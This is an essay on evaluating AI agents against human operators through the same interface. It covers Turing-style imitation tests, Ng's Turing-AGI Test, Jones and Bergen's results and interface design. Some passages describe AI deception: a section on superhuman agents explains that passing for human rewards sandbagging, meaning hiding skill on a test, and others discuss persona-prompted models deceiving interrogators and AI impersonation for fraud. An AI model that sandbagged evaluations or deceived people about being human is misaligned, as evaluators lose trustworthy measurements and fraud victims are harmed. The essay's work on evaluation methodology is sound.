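# Testing AI agents against human operators who use the same interface

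## What the test is and where it comes from

A matched-operator test is an evaluation in which an AI agent and skilled humans, the operators, do the same tasks through the same interface, and a judge applies the same rule to all of them. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. The interface is everything a test-taker can observe and every action it can take, including the speed and delay of each. For office work that means a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and perhaps a headset; for a robot it means the cameras and the controls of the arms. In stricter versions the judge is blind, meaning they don't know whether the agent or a person produced a piece of work. "Matched-operator test" is a descriptive name, not an established one, but the idea is old, and a new version appeared in January 2026.

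The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, delivered entirely through that computer. Ng's example is a call-centre job in which the subject is trained and then takes real calls, with feedback throughout. He compares this to employing a remote worker without a webcam. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

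Ng proposed the test in a short letter that opened the New Year issue of The Batch (2026), a newsletter from his company DeepLearning.AI. He left most of the design open. He did not say how many professionals should do the work, how large a shortfall would still count as performing "as well as" them, or whether the judge may know which subject is the machine. He mainly wanted to deflate hype. He thought companies were getting ready to announce AGI by setting a much lower bar for it, and that this misled students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. He would have been content to see every system fail. He also wanted the judge to keep the work secret beforehand, arguing that developers cannot tune a system to a task they have never seen.

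### Turing's imitation game

Ng took the name, and the judge who may ask for anything, from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with one that an experiment could answer. He started from a party game in which an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known to him only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to make him guess wrong, and the woman tries to help him guess right. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that he can't identify them by voice. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as he does with a man and a woman.

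That last clause contains a human baseline, meaning the measured results of human operators on the test's tasks, which short retellings of the game, including Ng's, leave out. The machine has to cause as many mistakes as a human deceiver does, but it does not have to be undetectable. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

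Turing used a teleprinter to hide the players' voices and to separate intellectual from physical capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. His interrogator could raise almost any subject, and his sample questions include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. But the interrogator could not demand practical demonstrations, so a player could claim to be strong without having to lift anything. Ng removes this restriction for the large class of activities that require only a networked computer, so his subject has to take the calls and not just talk convincingly about taking them.

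The result of Turing's test depends on whether judges can tell the agent from a human, while the result of Ng's depends on whether the agent does the task as well as the operators do.

### Judge, comparator and interface

Both tests have a judge who is free to probe, a human who does the same thing as the machine for comparison, and an interface that the human and machine share. A test can have any of these features without the others. Turing gave the example of a viva voce, or oral examination, in which the examiner tries to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. He described this as the imitation game without player B, the human comparator. In his imagined viva, the examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", then suggests "a winter's day", then points out that Christmas is a winter's day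 and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. Each question depends on the previous answer, so no list written in advance could contain them all.

Most AI evaluation uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A multiple-choice benchmark such as GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, has no judge to probe the test-taker. If people have answered the same questions, their results provide a rough comparison. Humans and machines also use the same interface, but it only presents a question and accepts a letter, so we learn little from it about how either would handle a day's work.

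An agent benchmark with an automatic checker comes closer to real work. SWE-bench gives a model a codebase with a reported bug, then runs tests on the model's proposed fix. The model works through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A harness may offer search commands and file summaries that programmers don't use, or leave out an ordinary code editor. So even when someone has tested human programmers on the same bugs, the programmers and the model may have used different tools. The checker also runs only a fixed set of tests, and can't add new ones when a fix looks suspicious.

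| Test | Judge free to probe | Human comparator | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | No | Sometimes | Question text only |
| Agent benchmark with automatic checker | No | Sometimes | Not required |
| Turing's imitation game | Yes, in typed conversation | Yes | Yes, a typed channel |
| Turing's viva voce | Yes | No | Nobody to share it with |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Yes, through days of work | Yes | Yes, a networked computer |

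*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for the "sometimes" in the comparator column. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 32.4 per cent compared their results with a human baseline. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, while 40 per cent relied at least partly on multiple choice. The sample ends in 2024, before much of the recent work on agents, so these proportions describe the tradition Ng complained about better than they describe the newest tests.

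### A day in a call centre

In an invented example, a telephone company is considering an AI agent for its help line. The agent and five trained operators each get the same workstation, with a calling program, the customer database, the company handbook and a form for logging cases. In the morning they study the handbook and take practice calls with feedback. In the afternoon each takes forty calls from actors playing customers with wrong bills, lost phones and contracts they want to cancel. One actor plays a fraudster trying to access somebody else's account. A judge then reads the logs and typed transcripts, with names removed, and marks each case as resolved or unresolved.

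Suppose the agent resolves 31 of its 40 cases. That figure means little by itself, because the cases might have been easy or nearly hopeless. If the operators resolve 29, 30, 32, 34 and 35, the agent is within the human range, towards the bottom. If they all resolve 38 or more, 31 is a clear failure.

If the agent instead gets a clean transcript of each call and can query the whole database with one command, while the operators listen through a bad line and click through six screens, the comparison changes. We can no longer tell from the 31 how much is due to the agent's own ability and how much to its harness.

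A judge who is free to choose the callers can also adapt the test to the agent's behavior. If the judge notices that the agent follows the handbook word for word, they can send in a caller whose problem the handbook gets wrong, which no fixed script would have included. But for the comparison to be fair, the judge must then send the same caller to all five operators, which makes it harder to tailor the calls to any one of them.

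### Adding a body, and adding jobs

Critics have called the original test too behavioural, too focused on language and too detached from the physical world. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) found it paradoxical that people who thought the test had set AI on the wrong track went on to ask for even more demanding ones.

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) argued that the candidate should be a robot, because people do far more than exchange typed messages. They also recognise, handle and describe real things. His Total Turing Test requires the robot to do everything that real people can do, in the real world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a human does it. One reason was that a system could reproduce a fragment of human performance in many ways, most of which would never extend to the rest, much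 as one could invent endless false laws of motion that fit a few objects in a few situations. He also doubted that language could work independently of experience with real things. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary alone goes from one meaningless definition to the next, unless experience has already tied some of the words to things.

Harnad's second reason looks weaker now than it did in 1991. He found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects on the basis of "hearsay", but language models that learn mostly from text have made that much easier to imagine. His first reason still holds, because fluent talk about a kitchen is poor evidence that a system can work in one.

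Harnad wanted to test for minds, and he conceded that no test of behaviour could guarantee one. A test of capability does not need to settle that question, but his later ordering of the tests is still useful. *Minds, Machines and Turing* orders them from "toy" fragments of human ability, through the typed or "pen-pal" test, to full sensory and motor performance, and then to sameness of internal workings. Ng's test sits between the pen-pal test and full sensory and motor performance. It adds speech and software to typed text, does not require a body, and drops the requirement that the machine behave like a human while it works.

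Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in a 2005 article, which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. AI programs pass when they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they do acceptably measures progress toward passing. His sample list includes paralegal, financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, took the sample from a catalogue of more than 1,500 jobs. He answered colleagues who might call the test far too hard by pointing out that humans do all of those things.

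*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that he later softened one condition. An AI would need only the capacity to automate a job, whether or not the job was actually automated, partly because many jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggested turning the idea into a set of vocational exams, one for each job, and admitted that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of them. A matched-operator test is unfair in the same way. It compares the agent with trained call-centre staff one week and trained bookkeepers the next, so an agent that keeps up with all of them has done something that none of them could.

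Nilsson's test measures progress as the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably, while Ng's test has no such denominator. Unlike Ng's, Nilsson's test has no probing judge and no human doing the same work for comparison, and it leaves the would-be employer to decide what counts as acceptable.

### What a score is evidence for

A capability is something a system can do, as distinct from what it happened to do on one occasion. The telephone company cares about the next hundred thousand calls, not those forty. In a chapter for the OECD, José Hernández-Orallo classifies AI systems by their abilities instead of their skills, knowledge or task performance.

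A dangerous capability is one that could cause serious harm, for instance by letting someone break into computer networks or sway large numbers of people. It can look harmless in a test. Talking a hesitant customer out of cancelling a contract is ordinary work for a human operator, but an agent with the same skill, running a million conversations at once, might be used for mass persuasion.

A general capability carries over from one kind of task to another, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. MIRI gives a contrasting example, an imaginary "Kludge AI" that bundles the best special-purpose programs. It would be superhuman at a few things and hopeless at most, and it would not count as general because it could not necessarily transfer what it had learnt in one field to another. Being dangerous is a separate property from being general. For example, a system that could only find flaws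 in banking software would be dangerous but not at all general.

Matched tests compete with two kinds of benchmark, text-only and narrow, which can overlap. A text-only benchmark presents tasks and accepts answers only as text, though it may cover many subjects. A narrow benchmark covers one kind of task, in any medium. A test of how well a robot arm folds towels is narrow but not text-only, while a set of school mathematics problems is both.

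The construct validity of these scores is the degree to which they reflect the capabilities they are said to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In the call centre, the phenomenon is competence at help-line work, the task is the forty calls, and the metric is the number of cases resolved. The task may be a poor test of that competence if the calls leave out the hardest part of the job. The metric may also be a poor measure of performance on the calls, since an agent could score well by giving everybody a refund.

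*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the evidence that psychologists would ask for. Content validity here means that forty staged calls cover everything a help line has to deal with. Criterion validity means that the afternoon's score predicts results on the real line over the following months. Psychologists would also check that the score agrees with tests of related abilities and is fairly independent of tests of unrelated ones.

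Existing benchmarks do badly on that last check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", agreed with one another as strongly as benchmarks with the same label did, and in some cases a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept. This is a reason to distrust the labels, but it doesn't prove that matched tests would do better, since they also share a format, days of work at a screen.

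Human exams have a related weakness. Ernest Davis argues in another OECD chapter that they are designed on the assumption that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence, so a score that is informative about a person may mean something else for a machine. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on bar exams: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Ng's test has the advantage that the judge assigns actual work rather than an exam that stands in for it.

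Generality is harder to get. The same paper repeats a warning from Raji and colleagues that presenting any benchmark as general-purpose is "dangerous and deceptive", and Ng's test, with AGI in its name, is open to that criticism. He would answer that the judge can choose any work, so the machine has to be ready for all of it. But succeeding at one job doesn't show that the machine is ready for any job, and Nilsson's denominator shows how large the difference is. Suppose the judge draws jobs at random from a long list, and the agent can do a fraction *p* of them. It passes a single test with probability *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that can do half the jobs passes one test half the time but ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, while an agent that can do nine-tenths of them passes ten in a row about a third of the time. A judge who looks for weak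 spots will find the gaps sooner than a random draw would, but a single pass, even after several days of work, is mainly evidence about the job the judge picked.

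## Choosing between passing for human and doing the work as well

The judge of a matched-operator test can return either an identification verdict, as in Turing's game, or a performance verdict, as in Ng's test. In the invented call centre, the judge reaches an identification verdict by reading all six sets of transcripts and guessing which set came from the agent, and a performance verdict by counting the resolved cases. An agent can do well on either measure and badly on the other. One that settles every billing dispute in the same flawless sentences does the job but is easy to identify, while one that rambles and mistypes like a tired trainee may pass for human even though half its customers hang up without an answer.

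An agent that passes an identification test can stand in for a person, through this interface and for this length of contact, without the people at the other end noticing. That matters a lot to anyone worried about fraud, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle future billing disputes. Passing a performance test is evidence that the agent will handle those disputes as well as human operators do, provided the sampled calls resemble them, but it doesn't show whether customers would take the agent for a person. Both tests can use judges who aren't told whether the operator is a human or an agent. The judge's only task in an identification test is to guess which it is. In a performance test the judge scores the work, and blinding only keeps the judge's opinion of machines from affecting the scores.

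### How far judges beat a coin toss

Suppose a judge meets the agent half the time and a human half the time, and let *p* be the share of correct identifications. The judge's advantage over chance is *d* = *p* − 1/2, which is 0 if the judge does no better than guessing and 1/2 if the judge is never wrong. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, took this measure from theoretical computer science and cryptography. They count the agent as having passed if *d* is no greater than a small chosen tolerance, ε. Turing's prediction that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time means a *d* of at most 0.2.

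The share *p* has to account for how often judges mistake the real thing for an imitation. Mitropolsky and colleagues ran games in which a language model questions a partner and decides whether the partner is another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. GPT-5.4 spotted Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation in 36 of 38 games but recognised real copies of itself in only 7 of 39, because it called nearly every partner an impostor. Averaging the two rates gives a *p* of about 0.56 and a *d* of only 0.06.

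Judges can also do worse than chance, which makes *d* negative. An agent with a *d* of −0.2 has passed by the usual rule, but it is still distinguishable from a human. The judges have detected a real difference and misinterpreted it, so reversing all their guesses would make them right 70 per cent of the time. Only a *d* close to zero suggests that the judges found no difference they could use.

### Why passing might be evidence of capability

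In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor argued that passing the imitation game would provide inductive evidence of thinking, but that the game does not define thinking. The evidence is like what we learn about other people by talking to them, and later evidence can overturn the conclusion. The same argument applies to capability. Open conversation can turn to almost any subject, so a machine that keeps up with a probing judge probably has abilities beyond those needed for the questions it was asked. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* is similarly cautious and treats the test as one piece of evidence among many.

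Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known counterexample to the idea that behaving like a human is enough for intelligence. It describes a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of an hour or less. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the judge has typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass for human, though Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces the long debate over whether similar behaviour is enough back to Block. The worry is that a system might produce human-like outputs without any genuine cognitive processing.

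Stuart Shieber answered Block in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In an interactive proof, a term from computer science, a questioner puts unpredictable challenges to somebody who claims to know or be able to do something. The chance that a false claim survives shrinks with each round, until the questioner can accept the claim with a tiny risk of error. Shieber treated the judge as this questioner and added a limit on the machine's size. The limit rules out Block's machine, because its table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

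Suppose the judge has only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, which is surely too few. A table for *n* turns then needs 1,000ⁿ entries. In the five-minute games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the median conversation had 8 messages, so the judge sent about four. Four turns need 10¹² entries, which a large data centre could hold. In the fifteen-minute games the median was 22 messages, about eleven of them from the judge, and eleven turns need 10³³ entries, far more than any computer can store. A long test is therefore a better reply to Block's argument than a short one.

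Block's machine is a practical worry for evaluators as well as a philosophical one. A language model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark is a small version of it, and a judge who can invent the next question is a good defence. But Shieber's argument rules out only a full lookup table. If judges keep to a narrow range of questions, a system may pass using simpler tricks, so the inductive argument is no stronger than the questions they ask.

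### Cues that only humans have

Robert French made the opposite objection in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), arguing that the test could fail an intelligent machine. He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They decide that a thing can fly only if observers cannot tell it from a seagull, so they reject helicopters and bats. French thought that Turing's test had the same fault, since a judge can ask questions whose answers depend on having lived a human life. He suggested asking players to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. People would broadly agree because of associations they had formed over a lifetime and could not list, and an intelligent machine without those associations would give itself away.

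Mitropolsky and colleagues prove a simple version of this point. Suppose all copies of agent B share a password, and B asks every partner for it. An agent that doesn't know the password will always fail to pass as B, however able it is. If the agent can question a copy of B beforehand, it can ask for the password and then imitate B perfectly. In French's argument, a human childhood plays the same role as the password.

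French's objection makes failure uninformative, but passing would still be informative, since a machine that got past the cereal question would have passed a harder test than necessary. His forecast has also held up poorly, because language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who had those childhoods. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to catch a model. They suggest that the training data contain so much about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that answers about such experiences may be fairly easy to imitate.

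Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought that the test also set the wrong goal. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises their 1995 paper as arguing that a successful program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble", and that researchers should build systems that amplify human abilities instead of mimicking them. Their advice about what to build is hard to rebut, and Turing's own sample dialogue supports it. His imaginary player pauses for about thirty seconds over 34957 + 70764 and then answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Whether their criticism also applies to the test as a measurement depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A game that rewards lying is a sensible test for an evaluator who worries that a system can lie convincingly.

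A newer objection applies to both verdicts. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Cambridge, describes a policy article in *Science* that argues we should stop asking whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Neither verdict measures everything worth knowing about an AI system, such as how much it helps its users. But someone deciding whether an agent can run a help line, or do what only a trained intruder could do before, needs to know how it compares with people who do those things.

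### Picking GPT-4.5 as the human

Jones and Bergen ran the fullest recent version of Turing's game. In each round an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system, both trying to convince the interrogator that they were human. After five minutes the interrogator chose which one was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,023 games. They delayed the models' messages so that the speed of the replies would not reveal which participant was the AI.

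The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should persuade the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could tell at least some machines from humans.

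*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results of a later version with longer, fifteen-minute games and 205 more people from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

| AI system | Persona | Minutes | Interrogators picked it as human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% | −0.23 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 | 56% | −0.06 |
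| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 | 38% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% | 0.14 |
| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% | −0.09 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 | 56% | −0.06 |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% | 0.33 |

*The five-minute rates come from Jones and Bergen and the fifteen-minute rates from Dolan. Each* d *is one half minus the rate.*

GPT-4.5 with the persona passes the Turing test by any usual standard. Without the persona, interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time, which still meets Turing's prediction that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

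The table is poor evidence of capability, though. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning. ELIZA, which has neither, did slightly better than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 without the persona did not significantly beat ELIZA in either group of participants.

If the capability being tested is passing for human, the persona can fairly be treated as ordinary elicitation, meaning the effort an evaluator makes to get the best performance a test-taker is capable of. The 73 per cent is then the true measure, and the 36 per cent reflects a poor prompt. But the model needed somebody to tell it what sort of human would be convincing. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that takes. An evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could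 do with the model should supply the persona, since a criminal would. To find out what the model would manage alone, the evaluator should also test it without the persona and report both results.

The interrogators' questions help to explain the results in the table. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typing error, and then the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a player not knowing something that any AI should know. A model therefore had to avoid showing too much knowledge, and the persona of a young person who used slang helped it do so.

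The result also depended on who was judging. Undergraduates picked LLaMa with the persona as human 45 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for Prolific workers. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 18 of 65 games against undergraduates, significantly below chance. It won 32 of 76 against Prolific workers, which was not significantly below chance, but a null result from 76 games is weak evidence that it performed at chance. The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they also did better with nearly every other strategy. Researchers at UC San Diego suggest that the undergraduates had more common ground to ask about, such as details of campus life.

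### Imitation scores beside performance scores

If passing for human were good evidence of capability, better models should imitate people better. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested imitation on a much larger scale in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including writing image captions, holding a conversation and naming the objects in a picture. They used 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges in 72,191 tests. In most tests, a judge saw one answer and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

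The judges did little better than chance. An earlier manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, averages the judges' success rates on human and machine answers, which equals *p*. The average was 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations, so *d* lay between 0.03 and 0.07. How well a model imitated people correlated only minimally with its scores on conventional performance metrics. For captions, a model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on the standard measures of quality, but BLIP imitated people better.

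Mitropolsky and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had nine language models, from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 down to the small Ministral 8B, each try to pass for each of the others in 2,160 games. The model being imitated was always the judge. They averaged each model's success as imitator and as judge into a "Turing score". Ranking the models by this score gave an order close to those on established leaderboards, even though the researchers had written no questions.

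The two studies differ in who is imitated. A model imitating a person who cannot do graduate chemistry can give itself away by knowing too much. A weak model imitating a stronger one can lack the ability as well as the right tone. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told the judges to ignore style and identity and to test substance, Claude Opus 4.6 still caught Ministral 8B in 24 of 25 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught it in all 25. Claude Opus caught Gemini in 55 per cent of games before this instruction but only 4 per cent after it, as one would expect if both can do the tasks that a judge is likely to set.

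That explanation covers only part of the evidence. When Claude Opus had to ignore style as the judge, it also failed to catch Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, in 18 of 25 games, although it had caught it almost every time before. When told to set harder problems, Claude Opus caught it 15 times instead of 7. The original ranking therefore depended somewhat on ability and a good deal on mannerisms.

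The results also depend on who judges. About 63 per cent of the conversations between models contained at least one question about mathematics, logic, science, coding or facts, far more than in the games with human interrogators. Mitropolsky and colleagues also tried four models as fixed judges of the same imitators and targets. With Claude Opus as judge, the order of the models agreed with the main ranking at every tolerance. With DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3 32B as judge, no order appeared at any tolerance above zero. These pilot runs had only ten games for each combination, but only the judge changed between them.

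Zhang and colleagues' data contain a similar contrast. Most of their judges read finished conversations, but those who chose their own questions and compared a person with GPT-3.5 directly were right every time, a *d* of 0.5. This was partly because the model's refusals revealed that it was an AI. In a second version, which used another model with its safeguards switched off, judges were no longer always right, though they still improved as the conversations grew longer. On captions, a simple statistical classifier beat the human judges, recognising 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine ones, compared with 67 and 46 per cent for people. The classifier had much more practice, and when the researchers gave it only as many labelled examples as the human judges had received in training, the humans did better. Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person therefore depends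 on the judge and how much practice the judge has had.

More time helps judges only if they know how to use it. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Opus was correct 40 per cent of the time after one question and 90 per cent after three. Gemini kept fooling Ministral 8B no matter how many turns Ministral had. Jones and Bergen's interrogators likewise failed to identify the persona models in fifteen minutes.

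A more mundane explanation is that half of the Turing score built by Mitropolsky and colleagues measures skill as a judge, which means designing questions and drawing conclusions from the answers, rather than imitation. From their published scores, one can calculate a rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. The correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, is 0.97 for the full Turing score and 0.73 for success at imitation alone. Among the six strongest models, the correlation for imitation alone is only 0.09. That figure is very uncertain, because there are only six models and four of them have nearly equal imitation scores, but it suggests that imitation mainly separated the strong models from the weak.

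The performance measure in Zhang and colleagues' comparison also has problems. Their detailed comparison covers captions, where the standard metrics, BLEU and CIDEr, measure how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions that people wrote. A model can lose marks for describing a picture accurately in different words. The weak correlation is therefore between how human the captions seemed to judges and how closely their wording matched human captions, which is quite different from comparing imitation with good work. Many of the models were also old or built for one task. In object detection, the best imitator, Detectron, did have outstanding scores on the standard metric.

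Both findings can therefore be right. Imitation tracks capability when the target is more capable than the imitator and the judge knows how to make the target demonstrate that capability. A test that has today's language models imitate people in small talk meets neither condition, because the models already have far more knowledge than most of the people they imitate and small talk does not draw out what the target can do. Mitropolsky and colleagues say that their game's agreement with leaderboards does not prove that it measures a single quantity such as general intelligence.

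### Why game bots outscored people

BotPrize, a competition that the computer scientist Philip Hingston started in 2008, based the imitation game on action instead of conversation. Bots and people fought one another in *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a shooting game, and the bots tried to pass for human. In the later contests, players judged one another during play with a special gun, which they fired one way to tag an opponent as human and another to tag it as a bot. A player's "humanness" was the percentage of tags it received that marked it as human.

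In 2012 two bots passed the 50 per cent mark for the first time. They were UT², by Jacob Schrum, Igor Karpov and Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by Mihai Polceanu. According to the university, both scored about 52 per cent, while the human players averaged about 40. If we give bots and people equal weight, judges were right about 44 per cent of the time, which gives a *d* of −0.06.

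Both bots passed by imitating people rather than by fighting better than them. The Texas team used an evolutionary algorithm to develop UT²'s combat behaviour, and found that a bot rewarded only for eliminating enemies developed perfect aim, which looked inhuman. They therefore made its aim worse at long range and during fast movement. They also had it replay recorded human movements when it got stuck, since bots often gave themselves away by bumping into walls. When an opponent seemed friendly, MirrorBot copied that player's movements after a short delay, and people tended to take this for human behaviour.

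Both bots succeeded by reproducing the signs that players associated with people, and one did so partly by shooting less accurately. Judges took real people for bots in about 60 per cent of judgments, so the 50 per cent threshold required a bot to seem human more often than the people did. The bots received positions and events as data, while the people had to watch a screen. That difference would spoil a comparison of skill, but judges could still vote on whether a player seemed human.

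### An agent better than any human

The handicap on UT²'s aim was no accident of that game. Suppose the judge meets one player at a time and sets a problem that the agent solves with probability *a* and a human solves with probability *h*, where *a* is greater than *h*. The judge says "machine" whenever the player solves it. If the player is the agent, the judge is right with probability *a*, and if the player is a human, with probability 1 − *h*. As each is equally likely,

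*p* = ½*a* + ½(1 − *h*), and so *d* = (*a* − *h*)/2.

A judge might ask for the product of two six-digit numbers within ten seconds, without a calculator. If the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time and people succeed 1 per cent of the time, a single question gives the judge a *d* of 0.49. The agent can reduce *d* to zero only by succeeding as rarely as people do. A smaller gap between *a* and *h* gives a lower *d* per question, but if the judge can ask many separate questions of the same kind, any lasting gap will push *d* towards one half. An agent that is better than every human at something the judge can test must therefore hide its skill to pass for human.

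When the agent is worse than the humans, the formula is the same with *h* and *a* swapped, so an identification verdict treats superiority and inferiority alike. Under a performance verdict, however, the agent passes if *a* is at least *h* − *m*, and any score above *h* counts as better than human. Here *m* is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against humans that still counts as "as good as".

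Identification tests have a serious defect for evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities, because they reward an agent for hiding superhuman skill. The most alarming agent is one that finds software flaws faster than any human expert, yet it would be more likely to pass for human if it slowed down and missed some of them. Such deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. A low score could therefore mean that the agent lacks the skill or that it has the skill and did not hide it, while a pass could mean human-level skill or a good disguise.

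Judging performance has drawbacks too. Somebody must decide what good work is, which for a sonnet or a difficult conversation is much harder than asking who wrote it. If the scorer compares the result with what humans did, as caption metrics do, agents again score well by imitating humans. The call centre avoids most of this because a customer's bill is either right or wrong. For jobs without such checks, blind judges can choose which of two pieces of work they prefer without guessing who made either.

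### Measuring impersonation

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know whether people can tell an AI from a human. A scammer who uses an AI to pose as a bank clerk and obtain passwords needs the victim to believe the clerk is human, and an excellent AI that people recognise as one is of no use. Bergen gives the examples of bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people into believing it is a real person, and Jones describes it as a game about lying. Multiple-choice benchmarks and counts of the calls an agent resolves don't measure this ability.

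Even so, a test of impersonation should resemble the situation it is about. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to find it. A fraud victim usually deals with one caller and has no particular reason to doubt them, so a model that fails the three-party game might still deceive many people. Zhang and colleagues' passive judges are closer to the victim because they did not choose the questions, but they too knew that some of the answers came from machines. For the telephone company worried about fraudsters, a more realistic test would have the agent and several human actors call trained staff, each claiming to be the same customer, on a day when most other callers were genuine. The staff would flag the calls they doubted, and the evaluator would compare how often they flagged the agent and the actors. The evaluator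 would also measure performance on the same calls by counting how often each caller got into the account.

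## Matching what the agent and the human can see and do

BotPrize could not show whether bots or people played better, because the two used different interfaces. A performance result always describes a test-taker using a particular interface, so the evaluator has to specify that interface before anyone starts. Ng specifies a networked computer with a browser and Zoom, but he leaves open whether the agent receives a web page as an image or as the underlying code, whether it may click fifty times a second, and whether it may write a program to do the work.

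### Writing the interface down

The easiest way to begin is to watch an operator do the job and note everything that person looks at, touches, remembers, looks up and asks about. Most of this falls under six headings, including observations, actions, and rate and delay. Observations are what each test-taker receives and in what form, such as a picture of the screen or the database record behind it. Actions are what each can do, including how many records one action can change. Rate and delay cover how often new observations arrive, how fast the test-taker may act, and how long results take.

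Memory and notes are the information that carries over from one action to the next. People remember earlier actions without any setup, but the evaluator has to decide what carries over for a language model, because the harness determines which earlier text the model sees again. Tools are the programs the test-taker may run. Outside help is anyone or anything else the test-taker may consult, including a supervisor, the web and other AI systems.

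The description of the interface should be exact enough for a stranger to rebuild it. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the documentation for a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, shows the level of detail needed. A model replies with either the name of an available action or a structured message containing exactly one action. To click on the grid, it must supply two whole numbers from 0 to 63. If the structured message is malformed, the harness prompts the model again, so a formatting error does not count as a bad move.

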